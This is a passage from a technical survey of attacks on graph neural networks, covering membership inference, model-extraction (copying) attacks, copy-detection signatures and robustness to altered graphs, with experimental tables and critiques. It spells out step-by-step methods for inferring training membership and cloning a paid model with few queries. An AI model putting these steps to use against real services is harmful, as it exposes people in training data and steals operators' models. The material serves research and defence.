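In one motivating example, a researcher trains a GNN on the social ties among COVID-19 patients, and an attacker who can see the whole social network wants to know which people were in the training graph. The attacker trains a shadow GNN on similar data, then trains a classifier to distinguish the shadow GNN's posteriors for members of its training graph from its posteriors for non-members. The table shows results on Cora, where half the tested nodes were members, so random guessing would give a precision of 50%.

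| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Attack precision | Attack recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, normal | 81% | 84% | 76% | 75% |
| GCN, overfitted | 93% | 58% | 60% | 58% |
| GraphSAGE, normal | 99% | 76% | 78% | 77% |
| GraphSAGE, overfitted | 100% | 70% | 67% | 64% |
| Graph attention network, normal | 76% | 83% | 69% | 68% |
| Graph attention network, overfitted | 91% | 53% | 71% | 67% |

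The normal GCN did slightly better on test nodes than on training nodes, yet the attack worked. Deliberately overfitting the GCN made the attack much less accurate. The overfitted model was also highly confident about most test nodes, often wrongly, so the attack could no longer use confidence to distinguish them from training nodes.

Olatunji and colleagues attributed the leak to the graph structure that a GNN builds into its predictions. Megha Khosla, a co-author, later tested the role of structure more directly by keeping the model fixed and changing the links in the queries.

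### Khosla's experiment

*Impact of Graph Structure on Membership-Inference Risk for Graph Neural Networks* uses three graphs. In Cora and Pubmed, a node shares its label with about 80% of its neighbours on average. In Chameleon, a network of Wikipedia articles, the figure is 25%.

Khosla built training graphs from 10% or 50% of the nodes in two ways. Random sampling picks nodes uniformly and keeps the links among them. Snowball sampling starts from ten random nodes per class, adds up to three neighbours of each, and repeats until the sample is large enough. Epidemiologists and social scientists collect data similarly, by following contacts. Snowball sampling favours well-connected nodes and can miss whole regions of the graph, but random sampling can leave few links to learn from. In a 10% sample of Cora, the average node had 0.32 links under random sampling and 1.68 under snowball sampling,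 compared with 3.9 in the full graph.

She trained a two-layer GCN, GraphSAGE and graph attention network on each sample, then queried every model with three sets of links:

- the original split's links, which join two training nodes or two test nodes but never one of each
- all the links in the full graph
- no links, so that each node arrives alone

The attack model is a small neural network that takes a node's posterior and the target model's loss on the node's true label (a measure of how wrong the prediction is). Khosla trained this network on the true membership of between 10% and 80% of the nodes and tested it on the rest, so that the quality of a shadow dataset would not affect the results. The score is membership advantage, which is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, measured at the cut-off that makes the difference largest. Guessing scores about 0, and an attack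 that finds 80% of members while wrongly flagging 10% of non-members scores 0.7.

The links included in a query greatly change the model's answers. Khosla compared each Cora node's posterior with all links and with none, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. With two classes, a change from [0.95, 0.05] to [0.5, 0.5] gives a divergence of about 0.5. For a GCN, the divergence exceeded 0.5 for 36.2% of nodes when the model was trained on a 50% snowball sample, and for 29.2% under random sampling.

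### Which links expose membership

The table shows membership advantage for models trained on 10% of the nodes, when the attacker already knows the membership of 10% of all nodes.

| Graph and sampling | GCN, split's links | GCN, all links | GCN, no links | GraphSAGE, split's links | GraphSAGE, all links | GraphSAGE, no links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, random | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
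| Cora, snowball | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Chameleon, random | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Chameleon, snowball | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Pubmed, random | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Pubmed, snowball | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

The original split's links usually expose the most, partly because they reproduce the neighbourhood each member had in training. In the previous section's example, the operator trained a single weight so that node a, linked to b, would have an output of 1, and the weight came out as 2. A query containing a and b returns exactly 1. The output is 4/3 if the query adds another neighbour with feature 1 that was absent from training, and 2 if the query contains only a, so the model fits its training data exactly only when the query matches the training graph.

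However, an outsider could rarely build these queries, because leaving out every link between a training node and a test node requires already knowing which nodes were in training. The queries themselves may also reveal membership. In the 10% random sample of Cora, training nodes keep 0.32 links on average and test nodes keep about 3.5, so the attack could be detecting the number of neighbours instead of anything the model learned. The scores for the split's links are most meaningful when the training and test nodes come from separate graphs. For other attackers, the columns for all links and no links are a better guide.

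An attacker may do better by leaving links out of the query. In those two columns, the attack on the GCN on Cora with random sampling scored 0.63 when each node was sent alone and 0.24 when every link was sent. The likely reason is that at least two-thirds of the training nodes in that sample had no links, so a query without links matches their training conditions. The model's accuracy on training nodes was 99% with or without links. With snowball sampling, most training nodes have some neighbours, and the two kinds of query were almost equally effective.

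This gives the operator a reason to keep control of the graph. A caller who supplies the subgraph can try several sets of links and use whichever makes the attack work best, even without knowing the real ones. A service that reads its own complete graph answers every query under the "all links" condition, which was the safest for GCNs in five of the six rows.

Extra edges at query time protect GraphSAGE much less than the GCN. Khosla's version of GraphSAGE has one set of weights for a node's own features and another for the average of its neighbours' features, so extra neighbours do less to obscure what the model learned about the node itself. The graph attention network behaved more like the GCN. When queries contained all links and sampling was random, the attacker's advantage against it was 0.22 on Cora and 0.14 on Chameleon.

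Khosla's January 2026 preprint of this study, *How does Graph Structure Modulate Membership-Inference Risk for Graph Neural Networks?*, stated that access to all links gave the lowest membership advantage for most models and datasets. The published version calls the effect "setting-dependent", which fits the GraphSAGE and snowball results better.

### Why the accuracy gap is an incomplete guide

Operators often use the gap between training and test accuracy as a warning sign of membership leakage. Khosla measures this gap as the percentage by which test accuracy falls short of training accuracy. The table compares two GCNs, again trained on 10% of the nodes.

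| Graph and sampling | Links in query | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap | Membership advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, random | Split's | 98.7% | 77.8% | 21.2% | 0.76 |
| Cora, random | All | 95.8% | 79.9% | 16.6% | 0.24 |
| Cora, random | None | 99.0% | 62.1% | 37.2% | 0.63 |
| Pubmed, snowball | Split's | 90.8% | 83.5% | 8.0% | 0.27 |
| Pubmed, snowball | All | 89.9% | 84.5% | 6.0% | 0.32 |
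| Pubmed, snowball | None | 88.6% | 80.3% | 9.3% | 0.16 |

On Cora, removing all the links produced the largest gap but not the largest advantage. On Pubmed, the advantage fell as the gap grew. Training on half of Pubmed shows the mismatch more clearly. The gap was 1.9% both with all links and with none, but removing the links cut the advantage from 0.26 to 0.04.

The gap between a GNN's training and test accuracy depends on which links it is given, even when its weights stay the same. On Chameleon, where linked articles usually have different labels, adding all the links narrowed the GCN's gap from 58 to 17 percentage points, mainly because training accuracy fell from 95% to 57%. Test accuracy rose only from 37% to 40%.

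The attack's high advantage on Pubmed with all links may have little to do with memorisation. Snowball sampling favours well-connected nodes, and a GCN's posteriors may reveal how well connected a node is, because the weights $1/\sqrt{\tilde{d}_u \tilde{d}_v}$ tend to add up to more for nodes with more neighbours. The other two models use weights that always add up to 1. When Khosla trained the models on half of Pubmed, the attack's advantage with all links was only 0.07 against these two, compared with 0.26 against the GCN. Running the same attack on a model trained on a different sample would show whether connectivity alone explains the result.

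### Comparing each node with itself

Khosla's attacker knows a lot but applies one rule to every node. This is a weakness, because some nodes are easy to classify whether or not they were in training. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* instead compares the target model's answer for a node with the answers of shadow models for the same node. In the simplest version of the attack, called BASE, the estimated odds of membership are

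$$\frac{P(\text{member})}{P(\text{non-member})} \approx \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\cdot\frac{p_v}{\bar{p}_v}$$

Here $p_v$ is the probability that the target model gives to node $v$'s true label, $\bar{p}_v$ is the average probability from the shadow models, and $\lambda$ is the attacker's estimate of the chance of membership before any query. If $\lambda = 0.5$, $p_v = 0.9$ and $\bar{p}_v = 0.6$, the odds of membership are 1.5 to 1, or a 60% chance.

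The graph version, G-BASE, also uses the neighbours of the node $v$ being tested. The attacker runs queries with and without $v$'s links and measures how the loss changes for neighbours that were probably in training. If linking $v$ improves those predictions more in the target model than in the shadow models, $v$ was probably in training with them.

With eight shadow models, the attacks had these AUC scores:

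| Graph and model | Earlier classifier attack | BASE | G-BASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Pubmed, GraphSAGE | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Flickr, GCN | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

The classifier attack, based on methods like that of Olatunji and colleagues, did no better than guessing on the larger graphs. If an attack of that kind fails, that is therefore only weak evidence of safety. Using the neighbours' losses helped on Pubmed and Flickr but not on Cora. Even the better attacks identified few members with confidence on large graphs. On Pubmed, G-BASE found about 5% of members at a false positive rate of 1%.

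### From measured advantage to a privacy guarantee

Researchers also use membership attacks to audit differential privacy. This is a guarantee, with strength set by a number ε, that adding or removing one record barely changes the distribution of outputs. Here the record is a node (a later section covers the version for links). For independent records, the guarantee limits an attacker's true positive rate to $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the false positive rate. An auditor can turn this around:

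$$\varepsilon \geq \ln\frac{\text{true positive rate}}{\text{false positive rate}}$$

An attack that finds 60% of members and wrongly flags 20% of non-members implies that ε is at least ln 3, or about 1.1, so an operator's claim that ε is 0.5 would be false.

Any success in telling members from non-members must come from the model if the two are exchangeable, meaning that swapping a member with a non-member leaves the probability of the data unchanged. Khosla proves that inductive training on a graph does not always satisfy this condition.

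In the proof, each node's record contains its features, its label and its neighbourhood within the training graph. In the four-node example, if a and b are in training and c is not, a's record lists b as a neighbour. Swapping b and c changes the training set to a and c, but a's record still lists b, which is no longer in the training graph. Only the original arrangement can occur, so the two arrangements have different probabilities. Snowball sampling adds another problem, because removing one node can change which others the sampling reaches.

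An attacker who knows the sampling method and all but one of the training nodes may be able to deduce the last one from the graph's structure, without using the model. Measured membership advantage can then exceed the differential privacy limit even if the operator's guarantee is sound, so it can't always be used as a lower bound on ε.

In transductive training, labelled and unlabelled nodes are exchangeable if the operator chooses the labelled nodes at random, because every neighbourhood comes from the same full graph, whichever nodes have labels. If the operator chooses them by snowball sampling, the nodes are no longer exchangeable.

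Some inductive audits should also remain valid. An example is an audit in which the operator includes each node in training by an independent coin toss, the guarantee covers removing a node together with its links, and every query uses the same full graph. The training graphs with and without a given node then differ only by a change the guarantee covers, so its limit on membership inference still applies. Problems arise when one node's selection depends on another's, or when the links in a query depend on which nodes were in training.

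*Bayesian Membership Privacy for Graph Neural Networks*, which Khosla wrote with Sinan Yıldırım, proposes a measure that includes the sampling. It limits the odds that a node was in training, given the model's output and the node's chance of selection:

$$e^{-\varepsilon_L} \leq \frac{P(\text{member} \mid \text{output})}{P(\text{non-member} \mid \text{output})} \leq e^{\varepsilon_R}$$

The two limits can differ because learning that someone was in the training set is often more harmful than learning that they weren't. A node with a 90% chance of selection has odds of 9 to 1 before training starts, so $\varepsilon_R$ must be at least ln 9, or about 2.2, even if the model outputs pure noise.

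Yıldırım and Khosla estimated $\varepsilon_R$ for models trained on a random quarter of Cora. For a GCN, the median estimate was 5.4 when queries contained all links and 8.1 when they contained none, which agrees with Khosla's finding that more links can hide membership. For a graph attention network, the median was 8.3 with all links and 3.5 with none, the opposite of Khosla's result. A few very exposed nodes might account for this difference, because $\varepsilon_R$ must hold for every node, while the membership advantage Khosla measured is an average. Under snowball sampling, all four estimates were between 6.1 and 6.9.

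### Defending label membership

Researchers can't fairly test a defence for the transductive setting by splitting the graph in half between the target's owner and the attacker, as in the previous section's link attacks, because a transductive model trains on the whole graph. Niu and colleagues therefore let the shadow model use the same nodes, features and links as the target. In the version they use for most results, the shadow model also has the same training labels, which they regard as the worst case for the operator.

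Their defence, Graph Transductive Defense, has two stages:

1. The operator trains the model on the labelled nodes. Whenever the training loss falls below a threshold, the operator softens the labels, giving the true class a probability $\beta$ and dividing the rest equally among the other classes. This keeps the model from becoming too confident about its training nodes.
2. The model predicts labels for the unlabelled nodes. The operator then continues training on those nodes alone, treating the predictions as true labels and softening them in the same way.

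The second stage works only because the unlabelled nodes are available during training. Labelled and unlabelled nodes both go through training, so their losses should be more alike.

The table compares the defence with an earlier one, LBP, which adds random noise to the posteriors. All the models are GCNs except the one for Chameleon, which is a variant designed for graphs without homophily. Niu and colleagues count a lower AUC as better protection. The last column shows what the same attack would score against their defence if the attacker reversed every guess.

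| Graph | Accuracy: none / LBP / two-stage | Attack AUC, no defence | Attack AUC, LBP | Attack AUC, two-stage | Two-stage, guesses reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 87.4% / 83.2% / 86.8% | 0.571 | 0.512 | 0.466 | 0.534 |
| Citeseer | 73.0% / 69.8% / 72.3% | 0.598 | 0.514 | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| Pubmed | 84.2% / 68.9% / 83.8% | 0.521 | 0.500 | 0.499 | 0.501 |
| Chameleon | 68.2% / 59.9% / 66.6% | 0.547 | 0.503 | 0.485 | 0.515 |

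The two-stage defence clearly preserves accuracy better than LBP. Its privacy advantage is doubtful, because an attack with an AUC well below 0.5 still separates members from non-members. On Citeseer, reversing the attack's guesses restores almost all of its original success. The most extreme case is another model on Chameleon, where the AUC fell to 0.305. Niu and colleagues present this as one of their largest improvements over LBP, but a reversed attack would have an AUC of 0.695, against 0.552 with LBP.

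The reversal probably happens because the second stage trains only on the unlabelled nodes. By the end, the model may fit them better than the labelled ones, so a low loss becomes a sign of non-membership. An attacker who knows about the defence could discover the reversal by training a shadow model in the same two stages. Softening the labels seems to make the reversal worse. On Citeseer, the AUC was 0.444 with the second stage alone and 0.404 with both parts of the defence.

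The attack was also weak before any defence was applied. Its AUC on these graphs was at most 0.598, even though its shadow model was trained on the target's own labels. Label membership may be hard to detect, but a method that compares each node with itself, as BASE does, would be a stronger test.

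## Copying a model with and without access to its training graph

An attacker can extract a model by training a copy on its answers. The attacker can then use the copy to undercut the owner's paid service or to plan evasion attacks without sending suspicious queries to the original. Researchers score a copy by its accuracy, the share of test nodes it classifies correctly, and its fidelity, the share on which it predicts the same class as the original.

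Letting callers supply the graph hides stored links from attackers but makes the model easier to copy. In the earlier averaging layer, the operator trained the weight to 2. A caller who sends one node with feature 1 and no links gets back 2, which is the weight and therefore the whole model. If the service reads a stored graph instead, the attacker can only query existing nodes, such as a, whose feature and output are both 1. An attacker who doesn't know that a is linked to b would conclude that the weight is 1. To work out the true weight, the attacker needs to know both the link and b's feature, which is 0.

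### Copying from inside the training graph

Wu, Yang and colleagues studied this harder case in *Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2022, first released in 2020). (They are not the teams behind LinkTeller or the 2024 link attacks.) The target is a two-layer GCN in the transductive setting. The attacker has some nodes in the training graph, for example by opening accounts in a credit network, and the service returns only the predicted class for each.

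The attacker may know the features of these nodes, some or all of the graph's links, and a labelled shadow graph. Leaving out the case of no knowledge, this gives seven attacks. An attacker with features and nearby links proceeds as follows:

1. They query their nodes and record the predicted classes as labels.
2. They collect the links around those nodes, out to two hops.
3. They estimate the features of the surrounding nodes, which they can't see.
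4. They train a two-layer GCN on the resulting graph, using only the labels from step 1.

The estimate for an unseen node $v$ in step 3 is

$$\hat{x}_v = \alpha\,\underset{u \in N_1(v)}{\text{mean}}\,\frac{x_u}{d_u} + (1-\alpha)\,\underset{u \in N_2(v)}{\text{mean}}\,\frac{x_u}{d_u}$$

where $N_1(v)$ and $N_2(v)$ are the attacker's nodes one and two links away, $d_u$ is the number of neighbours of $u$, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. This relies on homophily. In the toy example, with $\alpha = 1$, it would give b the same feature as a, and the attacker would again get the weight wrong. On real data, estimating the direct neighbours' features raised fidelity by only one to three percentage points, so the queries and links do most of the work.

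An attacker with features but no links uses an existing method to learn links that are useful for classification. An attacker with all the graph's links but no features gives each node a one-hot vector as its identity. The resulting copy can't classify new nodes, because they have no such vector. An attacker with only a shadow graph trains on that graph's own labels and never queries the target. The other three attacks add the shadow graph to each of the methods that use queries.

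The table gives results in percent. In the first three rows, the attacker queries about a quarter of the nodes. In the remaining rows, the target trains on one part of the dataset and the rest serves as the shadow graph.

| What the attacker has | Fidelity: Cora / Citeseer / Pubmed | Accuracy: Cora / Citeseer / Pubmed |
|---|---|---|
| Features, nearby links | 89.6 / 84.8 / 89.0 | 79.9 / 68.4 / 73.6 |
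| Features | 82.5 / 75.4 / 85.7 | 79.8 / 70.8 / 75.1 |
| All links | 80.9 / 60.2 / 72.8 | 76.2 / 54.8 / 65.2 |
| Shadow graph | 79.0 / 71.4 / 81.8 | 80.9 / 69.2 / 79.9 |
| Shadow graph, features, nearby links | 79.0 / 73.6 / 83.7 | 80.1 / 70.8 / 80.0 |
| Shadow graph, features | 80.7 / 72.7 / 81.8 | 83.2 / 69.9 / 79.9 |
| Shadow graph, all links | 79.1 / 73.1 / 81.3 | 80.0 / 64.9 / 73.7 |

The paper's headline figure of 84% to 89% agreement with the target applies only to the first row. The shadow-graph row is a useful baseline because that attacker takes nothing from the target. Their model is almost as accurate as the target and still matches it on 71% to 82% of nodes, since two competent models will agree on most easy cases. Letting this attacker also query the target raised agreement by at most about two points. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence of copying, and even 80% agreement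 may be too.

The best attack also uses far more labels than the owner had. On Pubmed, the owner trained on 60 labelled nodes, while the attacker queries a quarter of the graph, or about 4,900 nodes.

### Copying with a graph of the attacker's own

Shen, He and colleagues (2021), in *Model Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks*, attack a service that accepts a caller-supplied graph. The attacker has a set of nodes from the same source as the training data, such as another part of the same social network, but none of them need to have been in training. The attack works like this:

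1. If the attacker doesn't know the links, they create some. They start by linking each node to the 24 with the most similar features. An existing method called IDGL then adjusts the links and a small GNN together, to reduce classification errors while keeping the graph plausible.
2. The attacker sends each node with its surrounding subgraph. The service returns a posterior, an embedding (the longer list of numbers that the model computes before classifying the node) or a projection, which reduces the embedding to two coordinates for plotting.
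3. The attacker trains a GNN to reproduce these responses, whichever type they are.
4. They freeze that GNN and train a small classifier on top of it, using the nodes' true labels.

Shen and colleagues tested three target architectures on six datasets. They trained each target on 20% of the nodes, gave the attacker another 30% and tested on the rest. The table shows averages over all 18 combinations when the copy is a GraphSAGE model. The targets' own accuracy averaged 91.5%.

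| Service returns | Accuracy, real links | Fidelity, real links | Accuracy, created links | Fidelity, created links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 87.7% | 89.8% | 87.3% | 89.7% |
| Posterior | 87.3% | 89.4% | 87.8% | 90.1% |
| Projection | 77.0% | 78.0% | 76.6% | 77.8% |

Knowing the real links made almost no difference to the attacker's copy. The service runs the model on whatever graph it receives, so a query with invented links still returns a correct example of the model's behaviour. However, the copy's accuracy depends on how the links are invented. When the target was a graph attention network on Citeseer that returned embeddings, the copy's accuracy was 87.9% with links from IDGL, 73.7% with plain nearest-neighbour links and 41.1% with random links. The last two graphs had about ten times as many links per node as the real one, so these results probably understate how well those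 two methods can work.

The biggest weakness of this study is that the attacker has true labels for 30% of the nodes, while the owner trained on only 20%. Such an attacker could probably train a good model without stealing anything. In one case on Amazon's photo products, the copy was more accurate than its target (89.0% against 85.6%), which suggests that the attacker's own labels contributed a lot.

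Shen and colleagues compare their fidelity on Pubmed, 90% to 92%, with the 81.8% that Wu and colleagues got from a shadow graph alone, to show that queries help. But Wu and colleagues' target model was only 80.6% accurate, while Shen and colleagues' targets were all above 90%. Accurate models agree more often because they are right about the same nodes. A fairer baseline would be a model trained on the attacker's labels without queries and scored against the same target.

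The attack doesn't need many queries. When a GraphSAGE target returned embeddings on Pubmed, cutting the attacker's nodes from 27% of the dataset to 3% (about 590 nodes) reduced the copy's accuracy from 87.0% to 83.9%.

### Which setting is realistic?

In the attacks by Wu and colleagues, the attacker doesn't interfere with training, but must have nodes in the graph when the owner trains the model. Any established customer of a bank meets that condition. Shen and colleagues call these earlier attacks unrealistic because the attacker's nodes must take part in training, but they overstate this requirement by describing it as access to the training process. The assumption that the attacker knows the links around their nodes out to two hops is harder to justify, because some of those links join strangers.

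Shen, Seraj and colleagues (2026; a different Shen) take the opposite view in *CITED*, which presents a method for proving that someone has copied a model. They argue that the transductive setting is more practical because the graph in social or financial networks is fixed and globally known. This is also doubtful, because those networks gain accounts and payments every day, and there would be no need to infer their links if everyone knew them. The description fits an archive of published papers better.

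The attacker's task depends more on who supplies the graph than on whether the queried nodes were in training, which is what the two sides dispute. The attacker in *CITED* sends subgraphs, as in the inductive attack, but takes them from the training graph. The study by Wu and colleagues is more relevant to a customer of a service that stores the graph, whether or not the model is inductive, while the 2021 inductive study is more relevant to someone who can call an endpoint that accepts subgraphs.

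### Choosing which nodes to query

Querying a quarter of a graph is expensive and easy to notice. In *CEGA*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) assume that the service blocks bulk queries, so the attacker sends a few at a time and uses the answers to choose the next ones. The attacker knows part of the training graph, as in the strongest attack by Wu and colleagues, but here that includes the features of every node it might query.

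The attacker starts with a few random nodes and trains a rough copy. In each round, they rank the remaining candidates in three ways:

- by centrality, using PageRank, which favours nodes with many well-connected neighbours
- by uncertainty, meaning the entropy of the rough copy's prediction
- by diversity, which favours kinds of node that the attacker has queried less often

The attacker ranks the nodes in three ways, one of which is by centrality, then queries those with the best weighted average rank and retrains the copy. Centrality gets the most weight at first because the other two rankings depend on the copy, which is still poor.

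The table shows fidelity after 20 queries per class. AGE is a 2017 method for choosing which nodes to label.

| Graph | Random choice | AGE | CEGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coauthor-CS | 91.4% | 93.6% | 93.4% |
| Coauthor-Physics | 93.2% | 95.6% | 95.8% |
| Amazon-Computer | 88.5% | 90.1% | 90.8% |
| Amazon-Photo | 93.3% | 94.0% | 95.3% |
| Cora-Full | 74.1% | 75.7% | 77.9% |
| DBLP | 73.9% | 77.2% | 78.5% |

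CEGA beats random choice by two to five points, but its lead over AGE is small, and on Coauthor-CS it is slightly behind AGE. The results for random choice may be the most worrying for an operator. Coauthor-Physics has five classes and 34,493 nodes, so 100 randomly chosen queries were enough for 93% fidelity. A limit on bulk queries would not stop an attacker who needs so few.

Uncertainty is the most important ranking. Without it, fidelity on DBLP fell from 78.5% to 65.1%, well below random choice. Removing diversity made almost no difference to average fidelity on any of the six graphs.

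### Copying a graph foundation model

The models above each learn one task on one kind of graph. A graph foundation model trains on many graphs and can then classify nodes in graphs it has never processed. Xu, Qian and colleagues (2025) attacked one such model, GraphCLIP, in *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models*.

GraphCLIP has a graph encoder, which converts a node's subgraph into an embedding, and a text encoder, which converts a description of each class, such as "a paper about deep learning", into an embedding. It predicts the class whose embedding is most similar to the node's. The text encoder is a public language model that the owner leaves unchanged, so the attacker only has to copy the graph encoder. They send it subgraphs from public datasets and train a smaller encoder to minimise the squared distance between its embeddings and the ones they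 receive. They don't need the private text summaries that the owner used for training.

Xu and colleagues prove that a close enough copy will also work with the text encoder. Suppose the copy's embedding is within $\varepsilon$ of the target's for every queried node, and every new node is within $\varepsilon$ of some queried node under both encoders. The two embeddings of a new node then differ by less than $3\varepsilon$, by the triangle inequality. Class embeddings have length 1, so any two are at most 2 apart, and the gap between two classes' scores differs by less than $6\varepsilon$ between the target and the copy. The copy therefore predicts the same class as the target whenever the target's top score leads the next by at least $6\varepsilon$.

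The target has 128 million trainable parameters and took 56 hours to train. The copy, a graph attention network with 2.9 million parameters, took a little over two minutes, or 0.07% of the time, not counting the queries, which were unlimited in this test. The paper reports an average accuracy loss of 0.15 percentage points over seven graphs, but the figures in its results table give an average of 0.44, which is still small. The two models' behaviour differed more than these averages suggest. They disagreed on about one node in six, and the copy was 3.6 points more accurate than the target on Cora and 5.3 points less accurate on a graph of history books.

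The attacker doesn't need the training graphs, as the other scenarios show for the same kind of copy:

- When the attacker knew the features of only 10% of nodes (1% in the largest graph) and estimated others from their neighbours, average fidelity was 84%, compared with 83% for complete data.
- When they queried with three public graphs that the owner had not used, it was 79%.
- With 1,000 queries from a large citation network, fidelity on three other graphs, two of them also citation networks, was 83%. With 100 queries it was 73%.
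- With 1,000 queries from Pubmed it was only 64%, even though GraphCLIP had trained on Pubmed.

Queries seem to work best when they resemble the graphs on which the attacker plans to use the copy. A copy trained on queries from three academic graphs averaged 86% fidelity on those graphs but 65% on shopping graphs. Xu and colleagues also copied the model's behaviour on a single graph, and with 100 queries from that graph, the copy came close to the target's accuracy on several datasets.

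### Proving that a model is a copy

An owner who can't prevent copying may still want to prove that it happened. A suspected copy's agreement with the target on easy nodes is weak evidence, as the shadow-graph baseline showed. *CITED* therefore tests the suspected copy on a "signature", a set of nodes near the target's decision boundary, where independently trained models are more likely to differ.

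The owner first picks the nodes for which the target's predictions are least certain. The formula also includes the gap between the two highest class scores, but as printed this term is always zero, so the choice depends only on entropy. The owner then adds nodes whose embeddings and posteriors are close to the first group's, favouring nodes whose neighbours have different predicted classes. To test a suspect model, the owner queries it on these signature nodes and counts how many predicted classes match the target's. If the suspect returns embeddings, the owner instead measures the Wasserstein distance between its embeddings and the target's, which is how far one set would have to move to become the other.

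The experiments compared 15 copies with 15 independent models across five architectures. The AUC is the probability that a copy matches the target better than an independent model does. For one type of target, the AUC was 1.00 on all seven datasets using embeddings, and between 0.76 and 1.00 using classes. Three watermarking methods, which train a model to give preset answers to unusual inputs, scored between 0.16 and 0.71.

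This is a clear improvement, but not proof. Even if the test wrongly flags none of 15 independent models, the true rate of false accusations could still be up to 18% (at 95% confidence). The simulated attacker also aims a fifth of its queries at nodes near the decision boundary, which probably helps a signature made of such nodes survive copying.

A thief can weaken the signature too. On Coauthor-CS, removing 30% of the copy's weights reduced the test's score from 98 to 56, and further training on new data instead reduced it to 67. These scores appear to be AUCs in percent, which would make 56 close to chance. The paper describes the decline as slight, which is more accurate for the smaller graphs, where most scores stayed above 80.

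The owner also needs enough access to the thief's service to run the test. If the service returns only class predictions, the owner can't use the more reliable version of the test, which is based on embeddings. If it reads its own stored graph and accepts only node identifiers, the owner can't submit the signature unless the signature's nodes are already in that graph.

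## Robustness to altered graphs, and the problem of testing it transductively

The attacks covered so far extract something from a model, such as a link or a working copy. An attacker may instead want the model to make mistakes, for example so that a fraudulent account passes as an ordinary one. An evasion attack changes the graph after training, while a poisoning attack changes it beforehand, so the operator trains on the altered graph.

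Evasion works only if the service runs the model on the altered graph, so it doesn't affect stored predictions until the service recomputes them. If the service stores the graph, the attacker needs some way to write to it. A caller who supplies the graph can alter it freely, but this affects only the answer to that query.

A poisoning attacker must change the graph before training starts. In the transductive setting, the changes affect both the weights and the graph on which the model makes its predictions. In the inductive setting, they can affect the prediction for a new node only through the weights, unless the altered links are still in the stored graph near that node.

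Most research on defences against evasion has used the transductive setting. In 2023, Gosch and colleagues listed eight earlier studies of adversarial training for GNNs, all of them transductive, and showed that perfect robustness is trivial to achieve in that setting.

### A defence that stores the graph

In the four-node example, b's output is 0.5. If an attacker links b to d, b's output falls to 1/3, and a model that flags nodes scoring 0.4 or more would miss it. But if the operator runs the model on a saved copy of the training graph, b's output stays at 0.5 whatever happens to the live graph.

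Gosch and colleagues state this as two propositions. Let $\mathcal{B}(\mathcal{G})$ be the set of graphs the attacker can produce from the clean graph $\mathcal{G}$. Let $\mathcal{L}_{0/1}(f)$ be the number of test nodes that model $f$ misclassifies on the clean graph, and let $\mathcal{L}_{adv}(f)$ be the number it misclassifies under the worst attack:

$$\mathcal{L}_{adv}(f) = \max_{\tilde{\mathcal{G}} \in \mathcal{B}(\mathcal{G})} \sum_{i=m+1}^{n} \ell_{0/1}\left(f(\tilde{\mathcal{G}})_i,\, y_i\right)$$

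Write $\tilde{f}$ for the same model with a memory that replaces any altered graph with $\mathcal{G}$. The first proposition is that, for any GNN,

$$\mathcal{L}_{0/1}(f) = \mathcal{L}_{0/1}(\tilde{f}) = \mathcal{L}_{adv}(\tilde{f})$$

The memory costs no accuracy, because both versions give the same answers on the clean graph, and no attack can change those answers.

The second proposition is that if $f_{\theta^*}$ makes the fewest possible errors on the clean graph, then adding the memory gives the best possible result under attack:

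$$\mathcal{L}_{adv}(\tilde{f}_{\theta^*}) \leq \min_\theta \mathcal{L}_{adv}(f_\theta)$$

The proof relies on the fact that an attacker can always leave the graph unchanged, so every model makes at least as many errors under the worst attack as on the clean graph. No model can therefore make fewer errors under attack than the lowest possible number of clean errors, and $\tilde{f}_{\theta^*}$ achieves that number under attack. An operator could get the same result by training normally and keeping a backup of the clean graph.

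Neither result holds when new nodes arrive. The goal is then to minimise the number of errors on the new nodes under the worst attack, averaged over all the graphs that might arrive.

Restoring the training graph would delete the nodes the model has to classify. Suppose a new node e, with feature 1, joins the toy graph with a link to d. On the full graph, e and d both have an output of 0.5. If the operator admits e but ignores its link, the outputs are 1 for e and 0 for d. Accepting the link gives the right outputs, but the operator can't tell from the saved copy whether an attacker created the link.

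Remembering the training graph still gives some protection in the inductive setting, because the operator can undo any change to a link between two training nodes. An attacker who expects this will concentrate on links that involve new nodes.

### Where the earlier gains came from

The propositions show that a model could be robust by memorising the graph, but not that earlier defences worked this way. Gosch and colleagues tested whether they did by separating two techniques that earlier work had usually combined.

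The first is adversarial training, in which the operator attacks the model during training:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\tilde{\mathcal{G}} \in \mathcal{B}(\mathcal{G})} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell\left(f_\theta(\tilde{\mathcal{G}})_i,\, y_i\right)$$

Here $\ell$ is the training loss, and the sum covers the $m$ labelled nodes. Solving this exactly is too hard, so at each step the operator runs an attack against the current weights, then updates the weights using the altered graph.

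The second is self-training, in which the operator trains one model normally and uses it to predict labels for all the unlabelled nodes. A second model then trains on these pseudo-labels along with the real labels. In the transductive setting, the unlabelled nodes include the test nodes, so the second model trains on a good guess at every test node's label, made before any attack.

Gosch and colleagues trained a GCN on Cora normally, with self-training alone, with adversarial training alone, and with both. Most of the improvement in robustness came from self-training. Adding adversarial training to it helped only slightly, and adversarial training alone could make the model less robust. They found the same pattern with other architectures and on Citeseer.

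They then reached near-perfect robustness with a more flexible model, GPRGNN. It first applies an ordinary neural network to each node's own features, giving a table $H$, and then combines information from different distances:

$$\text{softmax}\left(\sum_{k=0}^{K} \gamma_k \hat{L}^k H\right)$$

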